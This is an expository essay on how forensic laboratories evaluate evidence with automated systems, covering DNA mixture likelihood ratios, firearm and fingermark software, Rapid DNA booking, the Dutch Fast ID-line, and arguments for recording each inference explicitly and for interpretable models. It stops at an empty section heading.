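Counting the contributors to a DNA mixture is difficult. Five alleles at one locus mean at least three people, but three people who share alleles can look like two. A small peak next to a tall one might be stutter or the only visible sign of a third person. Adding that person gives the program more ways to account for the peaks without the suspect, which will often lower the LR for a minor contributor. Some programs, including STRmix, accept a range for the number of contributors instead of a single number. They can routinely handle mixtures of up to four people, and some can handle five or six.

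The choice of propositions can matter even more. If the suspect says that his brother left the DNA, H2 has to be about the brother, who has about a 32% chance of sharing the suspect's genotype at this locus. The LR then drops from 39 to 3, and over ten such loci it drops from 8 million billion to about 59,000. Both calculations use the same DNA and software, and neither result is wrong, but each uses a different H2. Only the analyst can make sure that the program uses the H2 that matters in the case.

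Laboratories choose settings for the software, such as the height below which it ignores a peak as noise. Different programs can also give different likelihood ratios for the same DNA mixture.

According to guidance that Sallavaci cites, the software is an aid, and a person should review its output before the laboratory reports it. The reviewer cannot redo the calculation but can see whether the output makes sense. If the tall peaks plainly belong to someone with alleles 12 and 15 and the program gives more weight to another genotype for the main contributor, something has gone wrong with the run or the analyst's choices.

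Statistical models for fingerprints depend even more on human input, because an examiner usually has to mark the features. In a 2013 conference talk, *Forensic Science and Biometric Systems*, Champod showed markings made by three examiners, apparently on the same pair of prints. All three had concluded that the prints came from the same source. One set of markings gave a likelihood ratio (LR) of 723,657, while the other two gave LRs below a million-billionth, which is overwhelming support for different sources. If the examiners did mark the same pair, the difference came entirely from their markings.

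### Voices

Voice comparison needs a different kind of human choice. Morrison points out that a person's DNA profile consists of discrete values that don't change, whereas their voice varies each time they speak. A system therefore has to learn how much recordings of the same speaker normally differ, as well as how much recordings of different speakers do.

To compare an intercepted phone call with a recorded interview of a suspect, the practitioner needs recordings of other people from the relevant population, made under similar conditions. Clear studio recordings would make a speaker's voice seem more consistent than it is over a bad phone line, so the software could produce a misleading likelihood ratio even if it ran perfectly.

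### Fired cartridge cases and bullets

Firearm examiners look at the marks a gun leaves on ammunition. The firing pin and the breech face (the metal surface behind the cartridge) both mark the cartridge case. *Comparison and interpretation of impressed marks left by a firearm* (Riva, Mattijssen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that calculates a likelihood ratio (LR) from these marks.

A laser scanner measures the surface of each cartridge case in three dimensions. Software separates the two kinds of mark and calculates three similarity scores for each. A statistical technique condenses the six scores into two numbers, which plot the comparison as a point on a plane. As in the calibration described earlier, the researchers fit one surface to the same-gun points and another to the different-gun points. To get the LR, they divide the height of the first surface at the comparison's point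 by the height of the second.

The data came from two SIG Sauer pistols that each fired 60 cartridges of each of four types of ammunition, and from 79 pistols that each fired one cartridge of each type. Pairing the cartridges gave 1,770 same-gun comparisons for each pistol and ammunition type, and 3,081 different-gun comparisons for each ammunition type. The results showed that the reference data should ideally come from the same type of ammunition as was used in the case. No laboratory could fire 60 test shots in every case, but using seven shots (21 pairs) gave misleading results about as often as using 60.

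An examiner controls what goes into the system and how its result is used. Before using it, the examiner decides whether a gun made the marks, because manufacturing can leave lines that the software cannot tell apart from a gun's. Afterwards, the examiner checks the heights of the same-gun and different-gun distributions, whose ratio is the likelihood ratio (LR). If both heights are below 0.0001, the pair resembles neither group of comparisons, and Riva and colleagues propose disregarding the LR but keeping it in the case file.

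This rule catches only some comparisons outside the system's range. In one of the study's examples, the likelihood ratio is about 111 billion, but a few thousand different-gun comparisons cannot show directly that a result is that rare. The figure depends on the shape of the fitted surface where there are hardly any data, and the rule doesn't apply if only one of the heights is tiny.

Riva and colleagues also gave seven test cases to the system and to eight qualified examiners. The examiners' conclusions agreed with the truth in every case, while the system sometimes had too little data for a robust likelihood ratio. Seven cases are too few to show which is better, because an examiner who got a third of such cases wrong would still have about a 6% chance of getting all seven right.

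Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Objective evaluation of similarity scores derived by Evofinder® system*, carried out a far larger test, using bullets. They collected three bullets from each of 1,000 new Chinese police pistols of one model and used Evofinder, a commercial search system, to compare them. They then converted the similarity scores into LRs and counted how often the LR supported the wrong conclusion. The last column below is the false-support rate multiplied by 999, the number of guns in a search of all 1,000 that did not fire the bullet.

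| Mark on the bullet | Same-gun pairs with an LR below 1 | Different-gun pairs with an LR above 1 | Innocent guns with an LR above 1 per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippage mark, made as the bullet enters the rifling | 15.6% | 3.5% | 35 |
| Mark from the barrel's grooves | 2.7% | 0.87% | 9 |
| Mark from the raised lands between the grooves | 0.10% | 0.0074% | 0.07 |

A classifier that used all three scores misclassified only two of 1,985 same-gun pairs and six of nearly three million different-gun pairs.

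Casework would be harder than this test because the pistols were new, the ammunition was all of one type, and the researchers left out four deformed bullets, though bullets from shootings are often deformed. They also seem to have used the same scores to fit the LR curves and to count the errors, which makes a system look more accurate than it is. No examiners took part, so the study cannot show whether the software outperforms them.

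Dong and colleagues acknowledge Morrison's objection that likelihood ratios based only on similarity leave out how typical the marks are. They reply that this omission would make their ratios too low, so their conclusions would still hold. But a score based on similarity can overstate the evidence if two bullets are similar only because they share features that many guns produce.

### Why clean reference samples came first

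Systems that run without any review mostly handle samples taken from a known person. These samples usually contain plenty of material, and if one fails, the person can provide another.

A clean sample also has a predictable form, so simple automatic checks can catch many faults. Software reading a DNA reference profile can check that each locus has one or two peaks, that paired peaks have similar heights and that the control samples gave the expected result. Three peaks at several loci would suggest contamination, so the software can refer the profile to an analyst.

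In a crime scene sample, the same three peaks may be genuine. According to slides published by ISHI News (2023), more than half of the crime scene samples that laboratories analyse are mixtures. The slides also list low quantity and degradation as problems, and state that there was no "expert system", meaning software that interprets profiles without an analyst, for crime scene samples.

Full sets of fingerprints have similar advantages. An officer can repeat a smudged scan, and the search program can compare ten fingers. If an unrelated person's finger scored highly one time in 1,000, and fingers were independent, two particular fingers would both score highly one time in a million. One person's fingers are not fully independent, so the real gain is smaller, but it helps explain why an AFIS can make the automatic hit or no-hit decisions described earlier. An organisation can still send a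 set to an examiner if its score falls in a referral band or if fingers are missing or injured.

In 2016, the FBI approved a fully automatic instrument that produces a DNA profile from a swab. This was the first such approval, according to the manufacturer's announcement in Biometric Update's *NetBio’s DNAscan earns NDIS approval from the FBI*. Accredited laboratories could upload the instrument's profiles to the national database without manual interpretation or technical review.

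### Rapid DNA in police stations

The same technology has since moved out of the laboratory. Under the Rapid DNA Act of 2017, American police can use approved instruments when they book an arrested person. According to the FBI's *Guide to All Things Rapid DNA* (2026), an officer swabs the person's mouth and puts the swab in the instrument, which produces a profile in one to two hours without human interpretation. The profile goes into CODIS, the network of American DNA databases.

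CODIS immediately compares the arrestee's DNA profile with profiles from unsolved cases that pose a risk to public safety, and within 24 hours with all other crime scene profiles. A match in the immediate search automatically notifies the arresting police and those investigating the unsolved case. Officers need only about as much training to use the equipment as they do for a fingerprint scanner.

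The instruments produce a full profile from a mouth swab about 85–90% of the time. When one fails, the police must run a second swab or send a sample to a laboratory, which means 1,000 to 1,500 repeats for every 10,000 people. These failures are inconvenient but obvious. The success rate does not measure how often an instrument produces a complete profile that is wrong, and the guide gives no figure for that.

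The most serious risk may lie outside the instrument. If an officer mixes up two swabs, the instrument can produce two flawless profiles and attach each to the wrong person. The FBI's *National Rapid DNA Booking Operational Procedures Manual* (2020) therefore requires police to confirm the person's identity by fingerprint, or a comparable biometric check, when they take the swab, and to link the swab to the person's record before it goes into the instrument. Only certified operators may use the instruments, and the state agency in charge of CODIS audits each police agency every year. Under the FBI's *Standards for Operation of Rapid DNA Booking Systems* (2020), that state agency must also approve each police agency's procedures in advance.

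According to the FBI, one benefit is that police no longer need a separate step to confirm the arrested person's identity after a match, because they have already established it. Skipping that step saves time but also removes a chance to catch a swapped swab.

Crime scene samples remain under much tighter control. Since July 2025, laboratories have been able to search CODIS with Rapid DNA profiles from crime scenes, but only if they meet six requirements. For example, a CODIS laboratory's accreditation must cover the instrument, and qualified staff must interpret and review the data before any search. The FBI says it needs more work before it can approve automatic interpretation, even for crime scene samples from a single person.

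As of 1 May 2026, the FBI had not approved any Rapid DNA cartridge for crime scene samples. HSToday's *FBI Approves Thermo Fisher Scientific’s Rapid DNA Crime Scene Profiles*, which relays a company announcement, has since reported the first approval, for a cartridge called RapidINTEL Plus. An analyst still has to review the results. According to Forensic Magazine's *Rapid DNA Evidence Coming to CODIS*, at least seven states had already set up programmes to search Rapid DNA profiles from crime scenes against their own databases.

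A Dutch field experiment gives some idea of how much harder crime scene samples are to profile. *Introducing a Rapid DNA Analysis Procedure for Crime Scene Samples* reports that instruments produced a single-person profile for 65% of 97 blood traces but only 26% of 38 saliva traces. Still, police got at least one usable profile in 37 of the 47 cases and a possible donor in 25.

The figures also show why police are careful about what they put in the instrument. A saliva stain on a bottle may be too small to test twice. The FBI requires that enough of a crime scene sample be left for the laboratory to test it again from the start. If police only want a quick lead, the FBI suggests collecting two swabs and sending one to the laboratory. Only the laboratory's result can then be entered into CODIS or used in court.

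### Automatic reports on crime scene DNA

The Netherlands has gone further in automating the analysis of traces. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Fast ID-line* describes a chain of programs that analyses the DNA profile from a trace, compares it with people in the case and in the national database, and sends a report to the police and prosecutors. The report normally arrives within three working days. The laboratory spends most of that time preparing and measuring the DNA, and the software needs less than two hours.

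The system first handled traces from a single person and the main contributor to mixtures. It can report that it found a candidate in the database, that it found none, or that the findings strongly support an association with someone in the case. It can also report that there was too little DNA or that an expert needs to examine the results. In ordinary cases, the police receive the automatic results before anyone reviews them. A reporting officer later checks the results and signs a full report.

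The institute compares its experts to pilots who monitor an autopilot and step in when necessary. This comparison makes the arrangement look a little better than it is, because a pilot can correct the course before the aircraft arrives, whereas the police may already have acted on the first report when the reporting officer gets to the case.

Acting early is also the main reason to use these systems. Camera footage and phone location data may soon disappear, and police can request them more precisely if they know whom to look for. As in the airport example, a wrong lead does much less harm if police only save some footage than if they arrest someone.

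Before introducing the system, the institute tested it on invented scenarios and three months of past casework, then ran it alongside normal work. The system found the same database candidates as the manual process and correctly flagged the results that needed an expert. This is good evidence that it can replace the manual steps, but weaker evidence that the results are right, because an error that both processes make would count as agreement.

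The institute says the process involves no artificial intelligence, but the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists it as a "High-Risk AI-system" in its *Fast ID line* entry, last changed in December 2025. The entry's risk management field is empty.

In 2024 the institute planned to extend the system to people who had contributed less DNA to a mixture. Its new program, ProbRank, can calculate a likelihood ratio (LR) for each of the roughly 400,000 people in the database, taking peak heights into account. Experts name a person only if the LR reaches a threshold, which depends in part on the size of the database.

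If a program's LRs are well calibrated, the average LR for people who did not contribute is 1. So no more than one in x of them can have an LR of x or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 1. At a threshold of a million, a search of 400,000 innocent people could produce up to 0.4 false candidates on average, or up to 4,000 over 10,000 searches. At a threshold of a billion, the limit for all 10,000 searches drops to four.

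The actual numbers are often well below this limit, but those for relatives of the true contributor can exceed it because the calculation assumes that everyone is unrelated. An automatic system that makes thousands of searches needs a higher threshold than an analyst who compares one suspect, even if both use the same formula.

For three months, South Australia's forensic laboratory tried an even more automatic approach on cases without a suspect. *A lights-out forensic DNA analysis workflow for no-suspect crime (2023)* reports that a neural network read the profiles without a minimum peak height, and STRmix worked out who might have contributed. Scripts then compared the results with a copy of the state database without names.

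The system uploaded more profiles to the database and found more links than the laboratory's normal process, with "minimal" false links and wrong uploads. The abstract gives no numbers, so we can't tell how many true links the laboratory gained for each false one. A wrong upload deserves more attention than a single false link because it stays in the database and can produce false links for years.

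### Searching with poor fingermarks

Fingermarks from crime scenes pose a similar problem. Champod's talk described a test in which Flore Bochet searched 1,818 marks against about a million prints in a commercial AFIS. The software located the features without help from an examiner.

The correct source came first for 1,259 marks (69%), ranked between second and 500th for another 84, and was not among the first 500 for the remaining 475. A longer candidate list would therefore have helped very little. Champod concluded that examiners could check the first candidate for each mark and concentrate on the remaining 30% or so.

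He also considered sending the first candidate straight to the police as a lead. Because 31% of the first candidates were wrong, sending all of them would be reckless. He trained a classifier to predict which ones were right, mostly from the gap between the first and second scores, since the first candidate is more likely to be correct when that gap is large.

| | Sent to police automatically | Held back |
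|---|---|---|
| First candidate correct | 134 | 90 |
| First candidate wrong | 3 | 116 |

Champod presented this as about a week's work for a force that submits 340 marks. The force would receive 134 correct leads and three wrong ones, an error rate of about 2%. Examiners would still have to deal with the 206 marks held back, including 90 for which the software had ranked the right print first.

The test appears to have used only marks whose source was in the database, which makes the 2% error rate too low. If half the marks came from people who were not in the database, the first candidate for each of those marks would be wrong. If the classifier let these candidates through as often as it let through the wrong candidates in the table, the police would get about 67 correct leads and six wrong ones. The error rate would then be about 8%, with the same search program and classifier.

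AFIS software has probably improved since 2013, so these numbers should not guide a laboratory today, but the method is still useful. A force can decide how many wrong leads it will tolerate, then test the rule on its own marks and adjust it until it produces that many. The test has to include marks with no source in the database, or it will be easier than real casework.

### When automatic checks pass a wrong result

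Most automatic checks test whether a result looks normal. They are good at catching blurred scans and incomplete profiles but may miss a sample that the laboratory should never have put through the system.

The FBI warns that Rapid DNA instruments are less sensitive than ordinary laboratory methods and more prone to drop-out, which makes mixtures difficult to interpret. If the minor contributor's alleles drop out, a mixture can look like a profile from one person. The instruments used for booking will not accept other types of cartridge. This is a sensible safeguard, but it would not by itself stop someone from putting the wrong swab in an accepted cartridge.

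A fault in the equipment can be hard to detect because it can affect the result and the check in the same way. In an evidential breath-alcohol test, for example, the driver blows into an instrument that measures alcohol in the breath and prints a number, and no expert interprets the result. The instrument typically takes two breaths, tests clean air in between and measures a sample of known alcohol concentration. If the readings disagree or a check fails, police need another test, often of blood.

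Suppose the limit is 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath, and a technician calibrates the instrument with a mislabelled standard, so that it reads 5% too high. A driver whose true level is 34 gets a reading of 35.7 on both breaths, and the readings agree because the same fault affects both. If the known sample used to check the instrument comes from the same mislabelled batch, the instrument passes that check too. If 2% of the next 10,000 drivers have true levels between 33.4 and 35, the instrument would wrongly put about 200 people over the limit. An officer who studied each printout carefully would not detect the error.

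A software update can introduce the same error across a whole country at once. A human examiner can also repeat a mistake many times, but 20 examiners are unlikely to start making the same one at the same time. However, the system's consistency makes the damage easier to repair, because once somebody finds a fault, the laboratory can identify every case it affected.

Faults in such a system are difficult to find. In Dong and colleagues' study, Evofinder skipped some comparisons without explanation, including 11 of the 1,996 same-gun comparisons of slippage marks. The researchers knew because they had worked out how many comparisons there should be. In a real search, a detective would see only that the gun was not on the list, and would probably assume that it was not in the database.

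Missed associations generally receive less scrutiny than false ones. A person whom police wrongly link to a crime may protest, and an examiner may look at the evidence again before a trial. When a system wrongly reports no match, the offender has no reason to complain and the case stays open. A laboratory that judges its system by the complaints it receives will therefore tend to think that the system misses very few associations.

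One remedy is to send a random sample of finished cases to practitioners who don't know the system's result. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the practitioners recognise every error, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the system is wrong in only one case in 1,000, a sample of 60 would probably include no errors, and the laboratory would need to sample about 3,000 cases for the same chance of including one. Random review is therefore useful for catching a fault that suddenly affects many cases, but poor for measuring rare errors.

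To find rare errors, a laboratory can put samples of known origin through the whole process under invented names. It should include damaged, mixed and mislabelled samples, and marks from people who are not in the database, because testing only clean samples would repeat the assumption that samples are clean, which let the errors through. The laboratory should also repeat the test after every software update and change of equipment. The tests use some of the time that automation saved, but a few hundred samples a year would add little work for a system that handles tens of thousands.

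## The case for making every step of an automated evaluation explicit

A laboratory can plant samples of known origin to learn how often its system goes wrong. Finding out why it went wrong in a particular case requires knowing what the system received, what it did, and how a person or program got from its output to a conclusion. Bollé, Casey and Jacquet (2020), in *The role of evaluations in reaching decisions using automated systems*, argued that developers should design forensic software so that people can examine these steps. They were writing about systems that support forensic analysis, such as programs that classify abuse images, identify faces or find links between crimes.

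### Three evaluations

Bollé's *Evaluating Results from Automated Systems in Forensic Science* summarises three evaluations. One of these, performance evaluation, checks that the system is fit for the question and the data. For example, a program may be good at detecting that a video frame contains a person but unable to tell who the person is, so good test results for detection don't show that it can identify people.

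Understandability evaluation checks that the user knows what the output means. If a program shows a similarity score of 0.7, a detective might mistake it for a 70% probability that two items share a source. Bollé points out that users differ in expertise, so a display that is clear to one may mislead another. He wants developers and users to discuss what the users need.

Forensic evaluation draws a conclusion from the output. The user has to state the propositions, assess how probable the output would be under each, and check any assumptions. A laboratory can pass the first two evaluations and still fail this one. Its program may measure similarity accurately, and its analysts may know that the number is only a similarity, but they can wrongly link two crimes if nobody asks how often unrelated crimes look that similar.

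The paper bases its design recommendations on these evaluations. According to Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensic Evidence And Artifacts*, people should be able to evaluate whether a system suits a given forensic question, and developers should build in transparency from the start. The system should keep the context of each piece of information, let users formulate explicit hypotheses, and describe its automated steps clearly. It should also guide users through the evaluation and decision so that they can explain the result. Bollé adds that developers should be open about how they tested a system as well as how it works.

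These recommendations fit a recommending system best, because they assume a user who receives the output and has to explain it. Bollé is mainly concerned that this user is currently responsible for evaluating the output critically. A user without enough expertise may do this badly or not at all, and a lawyer can then easily challenge the conclusion. He argues that software that supported the three evaluations would relieve the user of some of this responsibility and ensure that some critical evaluation always happened.

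Nobody can hold a program responsible, so in practice the responsibility would move to its developers and to the organisation that uses it. They may know more statistics than a detective and have more time to think, but they know nothing about the individual case. Some of the evaluation therefore has to stay with the user.

### Two pairs of frauds with the same score

*Using computed similarity of distinctive digital traces to evaluate non-obvious links* (Bollé and Casey, 2018) is a good example of why the steps matter. Online fraudsters often change their email addresses, sometimes by only a few letters, so police who search for exact matches can miss a series of frauds by the same people. Bollé and Casey built a prototype that looks for near matches instead.

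The program compares usernames, the part of an address before the @ sign, after removing dots, dashes and digits. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. A common way to convert this distance into a score is

similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance / length of the longer string)

Suppose one fraudster writes from "rentairbnb" and another from "rent4bnb", which becomes "rentbnb" without the digit. Three deletions turn the longer name into the shorter one, so the score is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Suppose two other frauds use the invented usernames "udo.zwirbel" and "zwirbel". Without the dot, the first has ten letters and the second has seven. Three deletions again turn one into the other, so the score is also 0.7.

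Bollé describes real pairs like these in *Bridging the Gap*. In one pair, both addresses contained an uncommon name, and the researchers were fairly confident that the cases belonged to the same series. The other pair had the same score, but both addresses were variations on Airbnb, and the researchers were not willing to link the cases. The table gives a full record for the two examples above, with invented probabilities.

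| Step | Airbnb pair | Zwirbel pair |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the same offender commit both frauds? | Did the same offender commit both frauds? |
| Input | Two addresses, kept with the full emails | Two addresses, kept with the full emails |
| Cleaning | rentairbnb, rentbnb | udozwirbel, zwirbel |
| Comparison | 3 edits, score 0.7 | 3 edits, score 0.7 |
| Threshold | Above 0.44, so flagged | Above 0.44, so flagged |
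| Analyst's check | The addresses are similar | The addresses are similar |
| Probability of such similar addresses if the offender is the same (H1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability if the offenders are different (H2) | 0.1, because many fraudsters imitate Airbnb | 0.0001, because the name is rare |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 3,000 |
| Conclusion | Weak support for a single offender | Strong support for a single offender |

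The two columns are the same from the comparison until the analyst considers H2. If the prior odds that two frauds share an offender are 1:500, the posterior odds are 3:500 for the Airbnb pair and 6:1 for the Zwirbel pair. A program that reported "match" for both would hide this difference.

The record also lets critics challenge specific numbers. For example, two unconnected gangs might have bought the same stolen identity, which would make 0.0001 much too low. A recorded number can still be wrong, but anyone who disagrees with it can replace it and see how the conclusion changes.

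### Errors behind the word "match"

Bollé and Casey tested their program on 207 cases from the Geneva police. It compared 15,400 pairs of addresses and flagged the 597 that scored above 0.44. A manual check found that only 40 of them were truly similar. The researchers considered the false-positive rate of 3.63% reasonable for a dataset of this size, but 93% of the flagged pairs were false matches.

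They had chosen a low threshold because an investigator can discard a false lead but cannot follow up a link the program never shows. A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged only 225 pairs and missed one of the 40. An analyst who knows this will treat a flagged pair as a suggestion, but a colleague who later reads "match" in the case file may take it for a finding.

The researchers set the threshold using test addresses they had generated from random names, on which the false-positive rate was only 2.44%. They suggest that these addresses did not represent all the kinds of similarity found in real cases. Because they described how they made the test data, readers can see the likely cause of the difference and build a better test.

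The cleaning step can also cause a false match. The usernames "anna1987" and "anna2003" both become "anna" when the program removes the digits, so two different people would get a perfect score of 1. A typo in a police report could have a similar effect by making two different addresses look alike. An analyst can't see either problem from the score, but might spot both if the system has kept the original addresses and emails.

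Even a real similarity may not link two cases. *Using Distinctive Digital Traces To Evaluate Non-Obvious Links And Repetitions* (Bollé, 2018) gives the example of two nearly identical IP addresses. Both belonged to the same popular American provider, so the program correctly identified them as similar. But the provider had assigned one in California and the other in Massachusetts, which left little reason to connect the cases.

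A match can also support a different conclusion from the one people draw. The Airbnb pair is weak evidence about who committed the frauds, but it may show that fraudsters are using a particular method, which police could warn the public about. Bollé and Casey would keep such a link in the system and evaluate it against the hypothesis of a shared method. If the system stores only the link, another analyst may later treat the two cases as the work of one gang.

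Similar shortcuts occur in other reports on digital traces. *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (Casey, 2025) quotes a report stating that a location record placed a defendant's iPhone at the scene of a murder at the time of the murder. The record was centred two doors from the scene, with an uncertainty of 43 metres. According to Casey, the entry and exit times in such records are about three minutes to an hour later than the actual times. The phone may well have been at the scene, but the report presented an interpretation as fact.

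Casey calls another kind of shortcut an "obscured inference". An examiner who finds no messages between two men may write that there were no communications between them. The examiner knows only that the extraction and analysis found none. The men could have deleted their messages or used an app that the tool does not support, and the report should allow for those possibilities.

### Recording an inference in CASE

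The researchers later looked for a standard way to record such reasoning and used the Cyber-investigation Analysis Standard Expression (CASE), a shared format in which different tools can describe digital evidence, the actions people performed on it and the results. Casey, Barnum and colleagues (2017) set out the approach in *Advancing coordinated cyber-investigations and tool interoperability using a community developed specification language*. According to the Linux Foundation (2021), work on CASE began in 2014 as a collaboration between the US Department of Defense's Cyber Crime Center and the research organisation MITRE. By December 2021, the project was developing a way to represent inferences by people and computers and link them to the supporting evidence.

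Bollé proposes recording each inference with an identifier, the traces behind it, a hypothesis, the method, a scale for expressing certainty, the value on that scale, and the reasoning from the traces to the conclusion. Analysts should usually record at least two hypotheses to avoid bias.

One of his examples is a photograph on a phone that seems to show Rome's Ciampino airport. The two hypotheses are that the phone was at the airport and that it was somewhere else. The rationale might note that the picture was in the folder where the phone stores its own photographs, that its noise pattern fits the phone's camera, and that it shows details of a flight to Dublin, which the analyst can check with the airport. Whether the suspect was at the airport needs a separate inference with its own evidence, because someone else could have had the phone.

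An analyst could record the fraud example twice, once using only the score and once also considering how rare the words are. The hypotheses and traces would be the same, so a reader could see immediately that any difference in the results came from the method. This is the format's main advantage over an ordinary report, in which two analysts may describe their reasoning so differently that a reader cannot tell where they disagree.

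The format can make reasoning visible, but that reasoning may still be unsound. In Bollé's example, the value is the probability of the hypothesis itself, such as the probability that the phone was at the airport. An expert can only give such a probability by assuming prior odds, which depend on the rest of the case. It would be better to record how probable the traces are under each hypothesis, as the fraud table does, and leave the prior odds to the fact-finder. Bollé allows for different scales, so this should be possible, but a laboratory would have to choose to do it.

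The rationale is also difficult for a computer to check. Bollé told the session chair that an analyst can sometimes reach a conclusion with a simple rule, such as linking two cases if their similarity exceeds 0.6, but that context often makes the reasoning hard to formalise. A program can confirm that an analyst filled in the rationale, but it cannot easily check whether the rationale makes sense.

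CASE represents actions more easily than reasoning. *Adding Clarity to a Foundational Concept in Cyber Investigations* (Casey, 2026) shows a record of an examiner copying a hard drive. The record identifies the drive, the examiner, the place, the start and end times, the copying tool, the resulting image, and custody before and after the copying. Version 1.5 of CASE also lets users record the general technique, here disk imaging, separately from the tool, so a reviewer can find every use of the technique in a case regardless of the software.

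This means that any weakness in a general technique also applies to every more specific version of it. SOLVE-IT, a public catalogue of digital forensic techniques, lists each technique's known weaknesses and ways to reduce them. Someone could add username comparison to the catalogue with the warning that common words produce high scores. An analyst using any program of this type could then receive the warning automatically. This would be a practical way for software to take over some of the user's responsibility, as Bollé wants.

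A correctly formatted record can still be wrong. One of Casey's illustrations, a made-up keyword search, has an identifier ending in 20260715 but a start time of 1 July 2026. The identifier may not be meant as a date, but real records will contain similar discrepancies, and a program that checks only the format of each field will accept them.

Casey also expects structured records to make large language models (the technology behind chatbots) more reliable in investigations, because a program can check their answers against recorded facts. The check could catch an invented file or date. However, if an analyst has wrongly recorded the Airbnb frauds as the work of one offender, the check would confirm the mistake. Casey makes a reasonable argument for the design but reports no test of it.

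### The time it takes, and whether anyone reads it

Detailed records take time to write. If an analyst spent ten minutes writing up each of the 597 flagged pairs in Geneva, the work would take about 100 hours, mostly on pairs that turned out not to be similar. A laboratory could reduce this by letting the software fill in the addresses, edits, score and threshold. If the analyst then took 30 seconds to note why each of the 557 false matches was false and ten minutes on each of the other 40, the total would be about 11 hours.

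Those short notes are worth keeping. Bollé and Casey suggest logging analysts' corrections to improve the algorithm, and a later case may make a rejected link look more interesting. The same effort would be hard to justify for every routine step, such as opening a file.

A more serious objection is that users may not read the record, or may read it and still follow the output. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments with faces, showing a similarity value beside each answer made no significant difference to people's accuracy. The value was one extra number rather than a full explanation, but the result shows that more information does not automatically improve a decision. A long record could even make decisions worse if its thoroughness persuaded people that somebody else had already checked everything.

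Bollé's idea of guiding users through the evaluation partly answers this. Software could require the analyst to enter a second hypothesis and estimate how common the words in the address are before recording a link. But a busy analyst could still type "different offender" and "rare" every time, and the record would look perfect. In *Non-Obvious Links in Online Frauds*, Bollé and Casey (2019) planned to study how people evaluate near matches. This is the right subject because the benefit depends on what analysts do.

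A laboratory could measure the effect by planting false links, showing analysts only the match for some and the full record for the rest, and comparing how many they reject in each group. If the record raised the share rejected from 40% to 60%, about 100 false links in each group would give the laboratory roughly an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The laboratory should also plant true links, since analysts who reject everything would catch every false link.

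### Interpretable models and accuracy

Developers may not have to give up accuracy to make every step explicit. In *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023), Garrett and Rudin, a law professor and a computer scientist at Duke University, argue that both supporters and critics of "black box" systems wrongly assume that a model people can understand must be less accurate. In their view, "glass box" models, which developers design to be interpretable, can be as accurate or more so, and the government should have to justify using any other kind of model in a criminal case.

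For the frauds, an interpretable model could be a short scoring list. It might give one point for a similarity above 0.6, three for a rare name and four for a shared bank account, and refer any pair with at least four points to an analyst. The Airbnb pair would get one point and the Zwirbel pair four. An analyst could check the result in seconds, and a defence lawyer could ask why a rare name is worth three points.

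Such a model works best when somebody has already turned the evidence into meaningful facts. A face or a voice starts as pixels or sound waves, and much of the difficulty is turning these into features worth comparing. Rudin and other researchers have built image classifiers that point to parts of a picture and to the stored examples they resemble. Users can then see where the model found a resemblance, but they still have to trust a neural network's measure of similarity.

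It can also be unclear whether a model is interpretable. Developers of DNA software can publish their model of drop-out and stutter. A person can follow a simplified calculation at one locus, as in the earlier example, but no one can follow hundreds of thousands of them. Garrett and Rudin use "black box" both for models that are too complex to understand and for models whose owners keep them secret. Secrecy is easier to fix, because the owner can disclose the model and code. A defence expert could then test the program, even if it was still too complex to understand.

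PCAST's insistence on evidence of accuracy applies to interpretable models too. A model that performs badly is no use as evidence, however easy it is to follow. But developers of opaque systems also need evidence if they claim that theirs are more accurate. A laboratory can test both kinds of system on the same samples, and if the results are close, it should choose the one that its analysts and the defence can understand.

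A laboratory can follow much of what Bollé and his colleagues recommend even when the model is opaque. A face recognition network may turn two images into numbers in a way that nobody can explain, but the laboratory can still record which images it compared, what score the network produced, how often images of two different people score that high when the image quality is similar, and which propositions the examiner considered. Someone could use this record to find many of the errors described above, but not to discover that the network had relied on the background instead of the face.

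### Explanations added afterwards

Some developers try to fill this gap with a second program that explains the first one's output. Rudin objected to this in an earlier article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. Otherwise, the explanation must be wrong about some cases, and users may not know which.

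A developer might report how often an explanation agrees with the model, but a high rate can mean very little. In Geneva, the program flagged 597 of 15,400 pairs. An "explanation" that every pair is different would agree with the program on the other 14,803, or 96%, without explaining any of the matches. To be useful in casework, an explanation has to be accurate for the flagged pairs, particularly the one the analyst is examining.

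A written explanation may be even more misleading. Suppose a neural network links the two Zwirbel frauds because both emails came from the same provider. A language model that sees only the usernames and the result could write that the network linked the cases because of the rare surname. The analyst would find this convincing, and the surname is good evidence, but the explanation would be false. If the network linked other cases for the same bad reason, the analyst would have no warning.

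Recording the steps while the program runs avoids this problem for simple operations. The three edits in the fraud example are the calculation itself, so they cannot misrepresent it. A neural network can also record its intermediate numbers, but these mean little to a person.

Human rationales can have the same weakness, as Morrison's criticism of practitioners' explanations suggests. An analyst might decide that two cases are linked as soon as they see the score, then fill in the rationale with whatever supports the link. One protection is to have the analyst record how common the words are before seeing the score. A laboratory could then at least tell which reasons came before the score.

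### What good validation can replace

For a narrow, stable task, a laboratory that knows its system's error rate under realistic conditions may gain little from a detailed explanation of the system's internal workings. People rely on many instruments without understanding them. A driver who takes a breath-alcohol test, for example, needs an accurate reading more than an explanation of the physics.

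Validation alone is weaker when the same output can mean different things. A test based only on scores would give the Airbnb and Zwirbel pairs the same error rate because both scored 0.7. That rate might be correct on average for all pairs with that score but badly wrong for each of these two. Biedermann and Lau do not use aggregate accuracy as the criterion for relying on a result, because the fact-finder has to decide about one case.

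Developers could reduce the problem by measuring how common each word is and validating the resulting likelihood ratios. The analyst would then have less to add, which is a good reason to improve the software before asking people to write longer explanations of a poor score. But even an excellent program may not detect that a police officer mistyped an address, or account for the fact that the detective's question is whether two gangs share a method. The laboratory would still need to record the input, the propositions and the conditions under which it had tested the program.

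The reverse mistake is to treat a detailed record as a substitute for testing. The probability of 0.0001 in the fraud table is explicit, but an analyst could write 0.01 instead, which would make the likelihood ratio 30, and the record would look just as careful. Only data on usernames in unrelated frauds can show which figure is more accurate.

### When nobody reviews the result

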